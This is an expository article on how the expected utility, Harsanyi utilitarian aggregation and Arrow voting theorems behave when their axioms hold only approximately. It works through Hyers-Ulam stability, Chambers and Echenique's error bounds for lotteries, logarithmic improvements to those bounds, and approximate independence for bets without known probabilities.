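# Decision theorems under approximate axioms: expected utility, utilitarian aggregation and voting

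## The exact theorems and what it means for them to hold approximately

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, or ought to choose, among options with uncertain results. Social choice theory is the study of how a group can combine its members' preferences into one collective preference. Both fields work largely by axioms. A theorist lists a few conditions on preferences and proves that anyone who meets them all must choose in one particular way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility maximisation this way in 1944. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions, and John Harsanyi argued from similar axioms in 1955 that a social planner must add up people's utilities.

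The proofs assume that the axioms hold exactly, but real people and institutions satisfy them only approximately. Chambers and Echenique (2026) observe in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* that economists routinely overlook small departures from the axioms. Whether this is justified is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on the theorem.

### Expected utility

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered a person who ranks lotteries, and they required the ranking to meet certain axioms. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use a version with four:

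- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person finds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: if p is better than q, then mixing both with the same third lottery r, in the same proportion, leaves the p mixture better.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of p and r is worse than q.

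The proof also needs the assumption that probabilities multiply in compound lotteries, so a 50% chance of getting a ticket that wins 40% of the time counts as a 20% chance of winning.

These axioms imply that one can assign each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, so that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. If we write u(p) for the expected utility of a lottery p, then u is affine, meaning that u(λp + (1−λ)q) = λu(p) + (1−λ)u(q) for all lotteries p and q and every λ between 0 and 1.

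Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the utility scale with fruit. Someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana gets utility 1 and a coconut 0. The utility of a strawberry is the probability s at which the person is indifferent between a strawberry for sure and a gamble that yields a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. Suppose s is 0.7 for strawberries and 0.4 for apples. Independence allows the person to swap each fruit for its equivalent gamble, so a coin toss between a strawberry and an apple must have utility 0.55, the overall chance of a banana (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4). A person whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous but violate independence still has a utility function on lotteries, but it need not assign 0.55 to the coin toss.

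The choice of bananas and coconuts as endpoints was arbitrary. On a longer scale, with grapes at the top and lemons at the bottom, the banana might sit at 0.8 and the coconut at 0.2. The strawberry would then move to 0.62, the apple to 0.44 and the coin toss to 0.53, still halfway between the strawberry and the apple. In general, a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is fixed only up to positive affine transformation (Greaves, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*), so if u represents the person's preferences, au + b does too, for any positive a and any b.

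### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi applied the same apparatus to a group. Let individuals 1 to n have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities u₁, …, uₙ over a common set of lotteries, and let a planner, whoever forms the social preference, have one too, u₀. Add a Pareto condition, which in Harsanyi's original form concerns indifference: if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. Then there are weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that

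u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b for every lottery x.

Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, calls a function of this form a utilitarian aggregator. The indifference condition allows weights of any sign, so a planner who meets it may count somebody's gain as a loss. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, shows that the weights are nonnegative if the planner must weakly prefer whatever everyone weakly prefers. They are strictly positive if the planner must also strictly prefer an option whenever at least one individual strictly prefers it and everyone else weakly prefers it.

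Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's argument for the theorem uses only two people and a coin. Suppose Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. The planner's utility is 1 when both get bananas, 0 when both get coconuts, 0.4 when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and 0.6 when Ann gets a coconut and Bob a banana. Ann's own utility for an apple is 0.6, so by the Pareto condition the planner's utility when Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Bob's own utility for a strawberry is 0.5, so the planner's utility when Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

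The planner now compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person faces the same chances in both tosses, so both are indifferent between them, and the planner must be too. If x is the planner's utility for giving out the apple and the strawberry together, then half of x equals half of 0.24 plus half of 0.30, so x is 0.54, the weighted sum.

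The general reason is geometric. Each lottery corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the n individual utilities. A mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight segment between their points, so the points form a convex set. By Pareto indifference, lotteries that share a point have the same planner's utility, so u₀ depends only on the point. Since u₀ is affine, it changes at a constant rate along every segment of the set, so it must be a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. With two individuals, the graph of u₀ is a flat, tilted sheet, and the weights are its slopes in Ann's direction and in Bob's.

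Whether the formula counts as utilitarianism is disputed. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had added up the wrong quantity, because von Neumann–Morgenstern utility need not measure well-being. Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not refer to any single numerical quantity, and that Harsanyi was free to make it precise in his own way. The dispute does not affect the formula or the question of how far it still holds when the Pareto condition is slightly violated.

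### Arrow's theorem

Arrow allowed no utilities at all. Each of n people ranks a fixed set of alternatives, ties permitted, and a social welfare function turns each profile, that is, each list of n rankings, into a social preference. The conditions, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives them, are these:

- Unrestricted domain: the function covers every possible profile.
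- Social ordering: the social preference is always a ranking, complete and transitive, perhaps with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does society.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no individual whose strict preferences society follows in every profile.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if everyone ranks x against y in the same way in two profiles, society ranks x against y in the same way in both.

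Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives no social welfare function meets all five.

The two most familiar voting methods, pairwise majority voting and the Borda count, violate different conditions. If three voters have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, majority voting puts A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by two votes to one. This cycle violates social ordering. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, never cycles. In this profile, all three alternatives tie with three points each. But if the voters change their rankings to BAC, CAB and BCA respectively, A scores 2 and C scores 3. Each voter still ranks A against C as before, but society has gone from a tie between them to preferring C, which violates IIA.

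### Tolerance and distance

Asking whether such a theorem holds approximately requires two numbers. The tolerance ε is the largest violation of an axiom that its approximate version allows. The distance δ is how far the actual utility, belief or voting rule is from the nearest one that satisfies the axiom exactly. A theorem is stable if a small tolerance guarantees a small distance.

An approximate solution need not be near an exact one. The equation e^(−x) = 0 has approximate solutions for every tolerance (x = 10 misses by less than 0.00005) but no exact solution. Even when an exact solution exists, the distance δ to it can be much larger than the tolerance ε. For example, if x² is at most ε, then x can be as far as √ε from the exact solution 0, so a tolerance of 0.0001 allows a distance of 0.01. δ may also grow with the size of the problem. Suppose that utilities run from 0 to 1 and the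 bound is δ = nε, where n is the number of outcomes. With a tolerance of 0.001, the bound would be 0.003 for three outcomes, but for a thousand outcomes it would be 1, the whole length of the scale, and would rule nothing out. Chambers and Echenique's bounds for lotteries do grow with the number of prizes, whereas Nascimento's bound for Harsanyi's theorem, ε/2, is the same for any number of individuals.

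The general question goes back to a talk that the mathematician Stanisław Ulam gave to the mathematics club of the University of Wisconsin in 1940, according to Jung's *On the Stability of One-Dimensional Wave Equation* (2013). Rassias's *On the Ulam Problem for Euler Quadratic Mappings* quotes the broadest form of the question, which asks when one can change a theorem's hypotheses slightly and still have its conclusion be true or approximately true. Ulam's precise version concerned functions h between groups that should satisfy h(xy) = h(x)h(y). Given a distance δ, is there a tolerance ε such that every function that satisfies the equation to within ε lies within δ of one that satisfies it exactly?

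Donald Hyers answered a central case a year later. His theorem, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hyers-Ulam-Rassias stability* states it, concerns functions between Banach spaces, of which the real line is the simplest. If f(x+y) differs from f(x) + f(y) by at most ε for all x and y, then exactly one additive function a, one with a(x+y) = a(x) + a(y), stays within ε of f everywhere. Hyers constructed a by repeatedly doubling x. Setting y = x shows that f(2x)/2 lies within ε/2 of f(x). In the same way, f(4x)/4 lies within ε/4 of f(2x)/2, and so on, and these differences add up to at most ε. The values f(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ therefore converge to a limit a(x). This limit is additive because the error in additivity at 2ⁿx and 2ⁿy is at most ε, and dividing it by 2ⁿ makes it shrink to zero as n grows. For example, f(x) = 3x + 0.2 breaks additivity by 0.2 at every pair of points, and the construction gives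 a(x) = 3x, which is exactly 0.2 away from f, so no bound smaller than ε holds in general.

Some equations have a stronger property called superstability. For example, if a real-valued function satisfies f(x+y) = f(x)f(y) to within a fixed ε, then it either is bounded or satisfies the equation exactly.

The slogan for this family of results is the title of a 1986 paper by the economist Robert Anderson, *"Almost" implies "near"*. Anderson set up a formal language for saying that an object almost satisfies a property, and proved that any such object is near one that satisfies the property exactly. His examples range from commuting matrices to competitive equilibria. The general principle does not specify how the distance depends on the size of the failure, but Anderson showed by example how to strengthen it to include this relation. For the theorems of decision theory, most of the work is finding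 that relation.

### A cycle that almost closes

A small case shows the whole pattern. Suppose that someone reports how strongly they prefer each of three options to each other one. Write f(x,y) for the strength of the preference for x over y, with f(y,x) = −f(x,y), and let

f(A,B) = 3, f(B,C) = 2, f(A,C) = 4.5.

If these strengths were differences in utility, f(x,y) = u(x) − u(y), they would sum to zero around any cycle. The cycle from A to B to C and back to A sums to 3 + 2 − 4.5 = 0.5, so no utility function fits the reports exactly. The utility function u(x) = f(x,C) assigns 4.5 to A, 2 to B and 0 to C. Its differences match the reports for A against C and B against C, but give 2.5 for A against B, where the report was 3. The largest error is 0.5, the same as the sum around the cycle.

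This holds in general. Suppose that |f(x,y) + f(y,z) + f(z,x)| ≤ ε for all x, y and z. Fix any option z and let u(x) = f(x,z). Then

f(x,y) − [u(x) − u(y)] = f(x,y) + f(y,z) + f(z,x),

and the right-hand side is at most ε in size. The bound is the same for three options as for three million.

Averaging over the reference option instead of always measuring against C does a little better. In the example, this gives utilities of about 2.50, −0.33 and −2.17, with an error of one sixth on each pair. No utility can bring the largest error below one sixth, since the sizes of the three errors must add up to at least 0.5.

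The argument depends on knowing how strongly the person prefers one option to another. If they had reported only which option they prefer in each pair, the cycle of 0.5 would not have shown up, because A over B, B over C and A over C is a consistent ranking. If they had reported C over A instead, there would have been a cycle, but no way to measure its size. Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, so its approximate version needs another measure of failure. Elchanan Mossel's quantitative version of 2012 uses the share of profiles in which the group's preferences form a cycle.

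### Approximate axioms and weaker axioms

Relaxing an axiom by a tolerance ε differs from replacing it with a weaker axiom that must hold exactly. The relaxed axiom becomes the original as ε shrinks to zero, so one can ask whether the objects that satisfy it approach those that satisfy the original. A weaker axiom has no tolerance to shrink, and it may admit objects of a quite different kind.

Sen, for example, weakened the social ordering condition in Arrow's theorem by requiring transitivity only of strict social preference and letting social indifference be intransitive. He found that some rules satisfy this and all of Arrow's other conditions. Allan Gibbard then showed that every such rule has a group of oligarchs. Society strictly prefers x to y whenever all of them do, and never when any of them strictly prefers y. If the three voters in the earlier example are all oligarchs, their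 rankings ABC, BCA and CAB agree on no pair, so society is indifferent among all three alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably concludes that this is not a promising way around Arrow. We also learn nothing from Sen's weakening about rules that produce full rankings in all but a few profiles. With three people and three alternatives, each person has 13 possible rankings, so there are 13³ = 2,197 profiles. A rule that produces strict cycles in ten of them violates both Arrow's condition and Sen's weaker one, but it may be very close to a rule that always produces a full ranking.

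### The use of a nearby utility

Suppose that u is the utility that describes a person's actual preferences, that v is an exact expected utility, and that the two never differ by more than δ. If v puts x more than 2δ above y, then u must also put x above y, since

u(x) ≥ v(x) − δ > v(y) + δ ≥ u(y).

The two utilities can disagree only about close calls. The same arithmetic limits the cost of using the wrong one. If x has the highest v among the available options, then for any other option y,

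u(x) ≥ v(x) − δ ≥ v(y) − δ ≥ u(y) − 2δ,

so choosing by v loses at most 2δ as measured by u.

Suppose δ = 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and three options have v equal to 0.80, 0.76 and 0.50. The option at 0.50 is also the worst under u, because its v is more than 0.06 below the others. The top two may be in the wrong order, for example if u is 0.77 for the first and 0.79 for the second. An adviser who recommends the first then leaves the person 0.02 worse off than the second would. If v had given the two equal values, the loss could have been as large as 0.06. Chambers and Echenique connect this with an older idea they trace to Herbert Simon, that people and algorithms look for a choice not much worse than the best one. An experimenter can in principle measure the tolerance of an axiom and use it to put a figure on "not much worse".

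### Fixing the scale

These figures are meaningful only once the scale of utility is fixed. Multiplying u and v by 1,000 makes the distance between them 1,000 times larger without changing any preference. When preferences have an expected-utility form, only the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary. But if a person's preferences violate independence, they have no such form and determine only an order, so any increasing transformation of u represents them equally well. Chambers and Echenique point out that one could then make the distance as small or as large as one liked.

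Their remedy for lotteries is to require that both functions assign 0 to the worst prize, 1 to the best, and the same value as each other to every prize received for certain. The fruit scale suits this because it is built from indifferences. Even if a person breaks independence, one can ask which chance of a banana they find exactly as good as some lottery, provided that their preference is continuous and they always prefer a higher chance of the banana. A distance of 0.03 then means a difference of three percentage points in the chance of getting the best prize instead of the worst.

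When there is a planner, only the scale of the planner's utility matters. Nascimento shows that rescaling the individuals' utilities changes nothing, because the weights can be adjusted to compensate, whereas rescaling the planner's utility changes the distance in proportion. A tolerance of 0.02 is therefore strict or loose only relative to the oscillation of the planner's utility, the difference between its highest and lowest values. It is strict if the oscillation is 1, but it excludes nothing if the oscillation is 0.02. In that case, a constant halfway between the highest and lowest values is never more than 0.01 from the planner's utility, so even a planner who gives no weight to anybody would count as approximately utilitarian.

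## Nearly expected-utility preferences over lotteries

Expected utility theory has an approximate version with a short proof. Chambers and Echenique assume that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the usual axioms, except that one of them holds only to within a tolerance ε. They show that, for a given number of prizes, some exact expected utility lies within a fixed multiple of ε of the person's actual utility. Their multiple grows in proportion to the number of prizes, but a small change in the proof makes it grow only with the logarithm of that number, which is a large improvement when there are many prizes.

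### The axioms

Chambers and Echenique consider lotteries over a finite list of prizes and impose four axioms:

- Continuous weak order: preferences are complete, transitive and continuous.
- Extremality: some sure prize is at least as good as every lottery, and some sure prize is at least as bad.
- Monotonicity: between two gambles that yield only the best or the worst prize, the person prefers the one with the higher chance of the best.
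- ε-reduction of compound lotteries: the value of a mixture differs by less than ε from the same mixture of the values of its parts.

The last axiom relies on the fruit scale, with bananas at the top and coconuts at the bottom. Call a lottery that yields only these two a banana gamble, and let u(p) be the chance of a banana in the gamble that the person finds exactly as good as p. The first three axioms ensure that there is exactly one. Then ε-reduction requires that

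|u(λp + (1−λ)q) − λu(p) − (1−λ)u(q)| < ε

for all lotteries p and q and every λ between 0 and 1. For the earlier coin toss between a strawberry and an apple, which expected utility puts at 0.55, a tolerance of 0.02 allows any value between 0.53 and 0.57.

The axiom's name is a little misleading, because λp + (1−λ)q already stands for a single list of prizes with their overall probabilities, so there is no compound lottery left to reduce. The axiom limits the error from replacing p and q with their equivalent banana gambles, a replacement that independence permits in the exact theory. An experimenter can measure this error by eliciting three indifferences, for instance with a price list, a table in which the person compares the lottery with gambles whose chance of the best prize rises from row to row.

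For an example, consider Clara, who finds a strawberry exactly as good as a 70% banana gamble but also slightly enjoys not knowing whether she will get one. If a lottery gives a banana with probability b, a strawberry with probability m and a coconut otherwise, suppose that its value to her is

u = b + 0.7m + 0.06m(1−m).

When Clara mixes two lotteries with strawberry chances m and m′ in proportions λ and 1−λ, the error is 0.06λ(1−λ)(m−m′)². It is largest, at 0.015, for a fair coin toss between a sure strawberry and a lottery with no strawberries. She therefore satisfies ε-reduction with ε = 0.02, although no expected utility represents her preferences exactly.

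### The proof

The function u represents the person's preferences, since of two lotteries they prefer the one with the better matching gamble. The expected utility to compare it with takes its values for the sure prizes from u. If p gives prizes x₁, …, xₖ with probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, let

ℓ(p) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₖu(xₖ).

This function is the only affine function that agrees with u on every sure prize. Like u, it ranges from 0 to 1.

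Chambers and Echenique's first theorem is that |u(p) − ℓ(p)| < (k−1)ε for every lottery with k possible prizes, where k is at least 2. With two prizes, this is just the axiom applied to a mixture of two sure prizes. For more prizes, the proof goes by induction. Suppose that the bound holds for lotteries with k−1 prizes, and separate the first prize from the rest, so that p = p₁x₁ + (1−p₁)q. Here q is the lottery that the person faces if they learn that they have not won x₁. By the axiom, u(p) differs by less than ε from p₁u(x₁) + (1−p₁)u(q). By the induction hypothesis, u(q) differs by less than (k−2)ε from ℓ(q), and this error counts only with weight 1−p₁. Therefore

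|u(p) − ℓ(p)| < ε + (1−p₁)(k−2)ε ≤ (k−1)ε.

If there are d + 1 prizes in all, the error for any lottery is at most dε. The bound is smaller for lotteries with few possible prizes, and Chambers and Echenique note that many experiments use such lotteries.

A converse also holds. Suppose that u represents the preferences, ℓ is affine, and the two agree on the sure prizes and differ everywhere by less than ε. Then the preferences satisfy 4ε-reduction. To see why, let α be the chance of a banana in the gamble that matches p. Since u has the same value at p and at this gamble, and ℓ differs from u by less than ε at each, ℓ(p) is within 2ε of α. The same is true of q and of the mixture, each with its own matching gamble. Since ℓ is affine, its value at the mixture is the weighted average of ℓ(p) and ℓ(q), which is within 2ε of the weighted average of the chances of a banana in the gambles matching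 p and q. The chance in the mixture's matching gamble is within 2ε of ℓ's value at the mixture, so it is within 4ε of the weighted average of the other two chances.

The factor of 4 is large enough to cover any utility that represents the preferences. The proof measures u in chances of a banana, so u and ℓ agree on every banana gamble and half of these errors are zero, which leaves a factor of 2. So if a single mixture has an error of 0.05, every expected utility differs from u by at least 0.025 on some lottery.

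### How the bound grows with the number of prizes

For a lottery with 1,000 possible prizes, the theorem gives a bound of 999ε, which rules out almost nothing even with a tolerance of 0.001.

The induction is wasteful because it removes one prize at a time. Suppose that we split the prizes into two halves instead, so that p = λq + (1−λ)r, where q and r each have about half of the prizes. By the axiom, u(p) differs by less than ε from λu(q) + (1−λ)u(r). The errors in u(q) and u(r) enter with weights λ and 1−λ, so together they contribute no more than the larger of the two. If D(k) is the largest possible error for k prizes, then

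D(k) ≤ ε + D(⌈k/2⌉),

where ⌈k/2⌉ is k/2 rounded up. A sure prize has no error, so D(k) is at most ε times the number of halvings that it takes to get from k to 1, which is ⌈log₂ k⌉. For 1,000 prizes, the sizes are 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. That is ten halvings, so the bound is 10ε instead of 999ε, from exactly the same axioms. With a tolerance of 0.001, expected utility is then accurate to within 0.01.

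Splitting the prizes into unequal groups sometimes gives a smaller error bound than splitting them into equal halves. Each split adds an error of at most ε times the probability that the winning prize is in the group being split, so the total error is at most ε times the average number of splits needed to isolate the winning prize. If one of the 1,000 prizes has a probability of 99%, it is better to split it off first. Isolating any other prize then takes at most ten more splits, but the winner is one of those prizes only 1% of the time, so the bound is 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.1 times ε.

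This average turns out to be the exact answer to an older mathematical question. A function f is ε-convex if f(tx + (1−t)y) exceeds tf(x) + (1−t)f(y) by at most ε. It is ε-affine, in the terminology of Cabello Sánchez, Castillo and Papini (2005), in *Seven views on approximate convexity and the geometry of K-spaces*, if the two sides differ by at most ε in either direction. The utility u in Chambers and Echenique's theorem is ε-affine by assumption. Dilworth, Howard and Roberts (2001), in *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best Constants*, found the largest ε-convex function that is zero at every sure prize. Its value at a lottery is ε times the smallest possible average of whole numbers m₁, …, mₖ, one for each prize, subject to 2^(−m₁) + … + 2^(−mₖ) ≤ 1. These are exactly the numbers of splits that some scheme of splitting can achieve. The function is greatest when all prizes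 are equally likely, and with n = k−1 its maximum there is κ(n)ε, where

κ(n) = ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2(n + 1 − 2^⌊log₂ n⌋)/(n + 1)

and ⌊log₂ n⌋ is the logarithm rounded down. The extremal function is also concave, so it is itself ε-affine, and κ(n) is therefore the best constant for ε-affine functions that one compares with ℓ.

The table gives the three bounds as multiples of ε.

| Possible prizes k | Removing one at a time | Halving | Best constant κ(k−1) |
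|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 99 | 7 | 6.72 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 | 9.976 |

The mathematical literature developed similarly. Hyers and Ulam introduced ε-convex functions in *Approximately convex functions* (1952) and showed that each is close to a convex function. *On ϕ-convexity* (Makó and Páles, 2012) gives Hyers and Ulam's bound on the distance as n(n+3)/(4(n+1)) times ε, which is about 250ε for 1,000 prizes. John Green and Piotr Cholewa reduced the constant multiplying ε to roughly ½log₂ n. Miklós Laczkovich proved that the constant cannot be less than ¼log₂(n/2), so it must grow with n. Its exact value is κ(n)/2, or 4.988 for 1,000 prizes. This is half the figure in the table because the convex function need not agree with the original at the sure prizes, so it can be moved up to split the error evenly.

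Chambers and Echenique's axioms are slightly stricter than ε-affinity. Their u must be continuous, and it has no error on banana gambles. One can therefore treat the banana and the coconut as a single item when splitting. This lowers the constant from 9.976 to 9.975 for 1,000 prizes and from 1.67 to 1 for three.

An example shows that the logarithm remains. Suppose that, besides the banana and the coconut, there are 998 fruits, each worth 0.5 for certain, and that the person likes variety. They value a lottery at its expected utility plus 0.02 times the entropy, in bits, of the fruit they will get. (If the lottery might also yield a banana or a coconut, they count only the entropy among the other fruits, multiplied by the chance of getting one of them.) The entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the fruit. Mixing two lotteries adds at most one bit,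 the answer to which lottery the fruit came from, so the person never violates exact reduction by more than 0.02. But a lottery that gives each of the 998 fruits the same chance has an entropy of 9.96 bits, so the person values it at almost 0.70, although its expected utility is 0.50. Dilworth and colleagues show more generally that entropy is never more than one unit below their extremal function.

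With enough prizes, the error in this example can grow to the limits of the scale. At about 33.6 million fruits (2²⁵), the person would find the equal-chance lottery as good as a banana for certain, although its expected utility is still 0.50. Halving the weight on entropy would only raise the number of fruits needed to 2⁵⁰. So no single bound holds for every number of prizes, and the theorem does not extend to lotteries over infinitely many prizes. Cabello Sánchez and colleagues use entropy in much the same way to construct, on an infinite-dimensional set, a nearly affine function that is infinitely far from every affine function.

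The growth comes from the shape of the set of lotteries, which is a triangle for three prizes, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. In *Stability of Affine Approximations on Bounded Domains*, Protasov (2012) considers functions that are within ε of an affine function along every straight line. In general, their distance from a single affine function on the whole domain can grow with the logarithm of the dimension, but on a ball it has a bound that does not depend on the dimension.

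The axioms allow an error of nearly ε even at a lottery that is almost certain, such as one that gives a strawberry 99.9% of the time and an apple otherwise. The extremal function is zero at a sure prize but at least ε at every other lottery, however near, and a continuous utility can come as close to this as one likes by rising steeply. Chambers and Echenique observe that u and ℓ agree on sure prizes, and suggest that by continuity they should be closer together for lotteries that are almost certain, though a quantitative result would take much stronger assumptions.

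### Relaxing independence

Chambers and Echenique's second theorem relaxes independence itself, which is the more familiar axiom. By ε-independence, if the person is indifferent between p and q, then for every lottery r and every α between 0 and 1 there is some α′, less than ε away from α, such that

αp + (1−α)r ∼ α′q + (1−α′)r,

where ∼ means indifference. For example, suppose that p is a strawberry, q the 70% banana gamble that matches it, and r an apple. Exact independence implies that a coin toss between the strawberry and the apple is as good as a coin toss between the banana gamble and the apple. With a tolerance of 0.02, the weight on the banana gamble may have to be 0.49 or 0.51 instead.

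The theorem is that u and ℓ then differ by less than (d+1)²ε, where d+1 is the number of prizes. The proof replaces each prize in turn with its matching banana gamble. Each of the d+1 replacements can shift each of the d+1 weights by up to ε, which gives the factor (d+1)². For 1,000 prizes, the bound is a million times ε.

A shorter argument gives a much weaker bound. Suppose that p and q match banana gambles with chances α and β. In the mixture λp + (1−λ)q, replacing p by its gamble shifts the weights by less than ε, and then replacing q shifts them by less than ε again. The result is a banana gamble whose chance differs from λα + (1−λ)β by less than 2ε. So ε-independence implies 2ε-reduction, and the first theorem applies with 2ε in place of ε. The bound becomes 2dε, or 2⌈log₂(d+1)⌉ε by halving. For 1,000 prizes, the halving bound is 20ε.

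Unlike ε-reduction, ε-independence includes a requirement that no choice of ε relaxes. If we choose r to be q, the right-hand side is a mixture of q with q, which is q whatever α′ is. So whenever a person is indifferent between p and q, they must be indifferent between q and every mixture of the two. Decision theorists call this property betweenness. Clara violates it. She is indifferent between a strawberry and a 70% banana gamble, but a coin toss between the two gives a banana with probability 0.35 and a strawberry with probability 0.5, and she values it at 0.715. She therefore fails ε-independence for every ε, even though her utility is always within 0.015 of an expected utility.

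Chambers and Echenique leave open whether their second theorem has a converse. Clara's case shows that a converse cannot take the same form as the first theorem's, because a preference can be close to an expected utility and still violate betweenness. A converse would have to assume betweenness separately.

The proof also uses monotonicity, which the second theorem does not list among its assumptions. It follows from them when ε is below 1, unless the person is indifferent among all lotteries. Betweenness ensures that banana gambles never get worse as the chance of a banana rises. The person also cannot be indifferent across an interval of these gambles, because mixing the gambles at its two ends with one just outside it would require weights that differ by almost 1.

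### The cost of choosing by expected utility

Suppose an adviser knows only that there are three prizes, that someone satisfies ε-reduction with ε = 0.02, and that a strawberry is worth 0.7 to them. The adviser wants to evaluate a lottery that gives a banana with probability 0.2, a strawberry with probability 0.5 and a coconut with probability 0.3. Its expected utility is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55.

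The first theorem allows an error of 2ε, so the true value could be anywhere between 0.51 and 0.59. We can narrow this range by grouping the banana and the coconut into a banana gamble, which has a 40% chance of a banana and is worth exactly 0.4. The lottery is then a coin toss between this gamble and a strawberry. Applying the axiom once puts its value within 0.02 of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, or between 0.53 and 0.57. Clara's value is 0.565. The same grouping works for every lottery over three prizes, so the distance δ is at most 0.02.

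Choosing by a nearby utility loses at most 2δ, so the person loses at most 0.04 if the adviser always recommends the option with the highest expected utility. With the theorem's own bound of 2ε, the limit on the loss would be 0.08. If either the recommended option or the best alternative is a banana gamble, only the other one can have an error, so the loss is at most 0.02.

Clara would lose less than the guarantee allows. Her errors all go in the same direction and range from 0 to 0.015, so she never loses more than 0.015 when she chooses by expected utility. She loses that much if she takes a sure strawberry instead of the coin toss between a strawberry and a 70% banana gamble, which has the same expected utility of 0.7. With 1,000 prizes and the same tolerance of 0.02, the general guarantee would only limit the loss to 0.4.

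### Preferences that the theorem does not cover

The tolerance applies to one axiom. The others must hold exactly, and the construction of u breaks down without them.

Suppose someone finds coconuts so bad that they prefer any lottery without them to any lottery with them, however small the chance. Then no banana gamble matches a strawberry, because a sure banana is better and every other banana gamble is worse, since it might yield a coconut. This person violates continuity, and u(strawberry) does not exist. A person with incomplete preferences may be unable to compare a strawberry with any gamble that gives a banana with a probability between 60% and 80%, in which case u(strawberry) has no single value.

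If preferences are intransitive, u may exist but fail to describe choices. Someone might be indifferent between a strawberry and a 70% chance of a banana, and between an apple and a 40% chance of a banana, yet choose the apple over the strawberry. An experimenter could elicit the three indifferences needed to test ε-reduction, find that they satisfy the axiom perfectly, and still miss this intransitivity. Dziewulski (2025), in *A revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, starts from choices that may be inconsistent in this way. In his model, people choose an option only if its utility is not significantly lower than that of any other available option. He shows that choices fit the model exactly when the strict preferences they reveal contain no cycles, but the utility need not be an expected utility.

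The theorem also requires a single tolerance, ε, that holds for every pair of lotteries and every way of mixing them. An experiment can test only finitely many mixtures, so the largest error it finds is only a lower bound on ε. For example, the Allais choices, which involve four lotteries, show that ε is above zero for many people but give no upper bound. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2019) avoids this problem by working from a finite set of choices. For any number e, it characterises the datasets that fit a model within e of expected utility, where the deviation may be in beliefs, utility or perceived prices. Here e measures how far the observed choices are from the theory, not the size of errors on lotteries outside the experiment.

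## Approximate axioms for choices under uncertainty and over time

For lotteries, the distance from expected utility can grow with the number of prizes. It does not grow this way for bets on events of unknown probability, such as tomorrow's weather, because one can double a bet's payoffs repeatedly. One cannot do the same with a lottery's probabilities, which must add up to 1. Chambers and Echenique apply Hyers's doubling method to such bets and to payments at different dates.

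### Bets without known probabilities

An act is a list of payments, one for each possible state of the world. If the states are rain and dry weather, the act (10, 0) pays $10 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Chambers and Echenique treat the payments as utilities, or as money for someone who is neutral toward ordinary risk. They assume preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that more money in every state is better. Each act x then has exactly one sure payment that the person finds just as good, and u(x) is that payment in dollars.

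Someone with subjective probabilities p₁, …, p_d for the d states values an act at its expected payment, v(x) = p₁x₁ + … + p_dx_d. For such a person, an even mixture of two acts, which pays the average of their payments in each state, is worth the average of their values. The approximate version of independence allows an error:

|u((x+y)/2) − ½u(x) − ½u(y)| ≤ φ(x,y).

The tolerance φ may differ from one pair of acts to another. In the simplest case, it is the same dollar amount ε for every pair. Chambers and Echenique show that u then lies within 2ε of some expected payment v, however many states there are.

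### The doubling method

The proof starts by mixing the act 2x evenly with the act that pays nothing. The mixture is x, and the act that pays nothing has value 0, so u(x) differs from ½u(2x) by at most ε. As in Hyers's proof, each further doubling contributes at most half as much as the one before, so the differences add up to at most

ε + ε/2 + ε/4 + … = 2ε,

and the values u(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ converge to a limit v(x) that is within 2ε of u(x).

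The limit v satisfies independence exactly, because the violation again vanishes when divided by 2ⁿ. So v((x+y)/2) = ½v(x) + ½v(y), and since v is zero for the act that pays nothing, v(x+y) = v(x) + v(y). Additivity alone does not guarantee linearity, but v also never falls when payments rise, so it must have the linear form p₁x₁ + … + p_dx_d. The coefficients add up to 1 because a sure dollar is worth a dollar, so they can serve as probabilities. The probability of rain is the limit of u(2ⁿ, 0)/2ⁿ, the price per dollar at which the person would trade a very large bet on rain.

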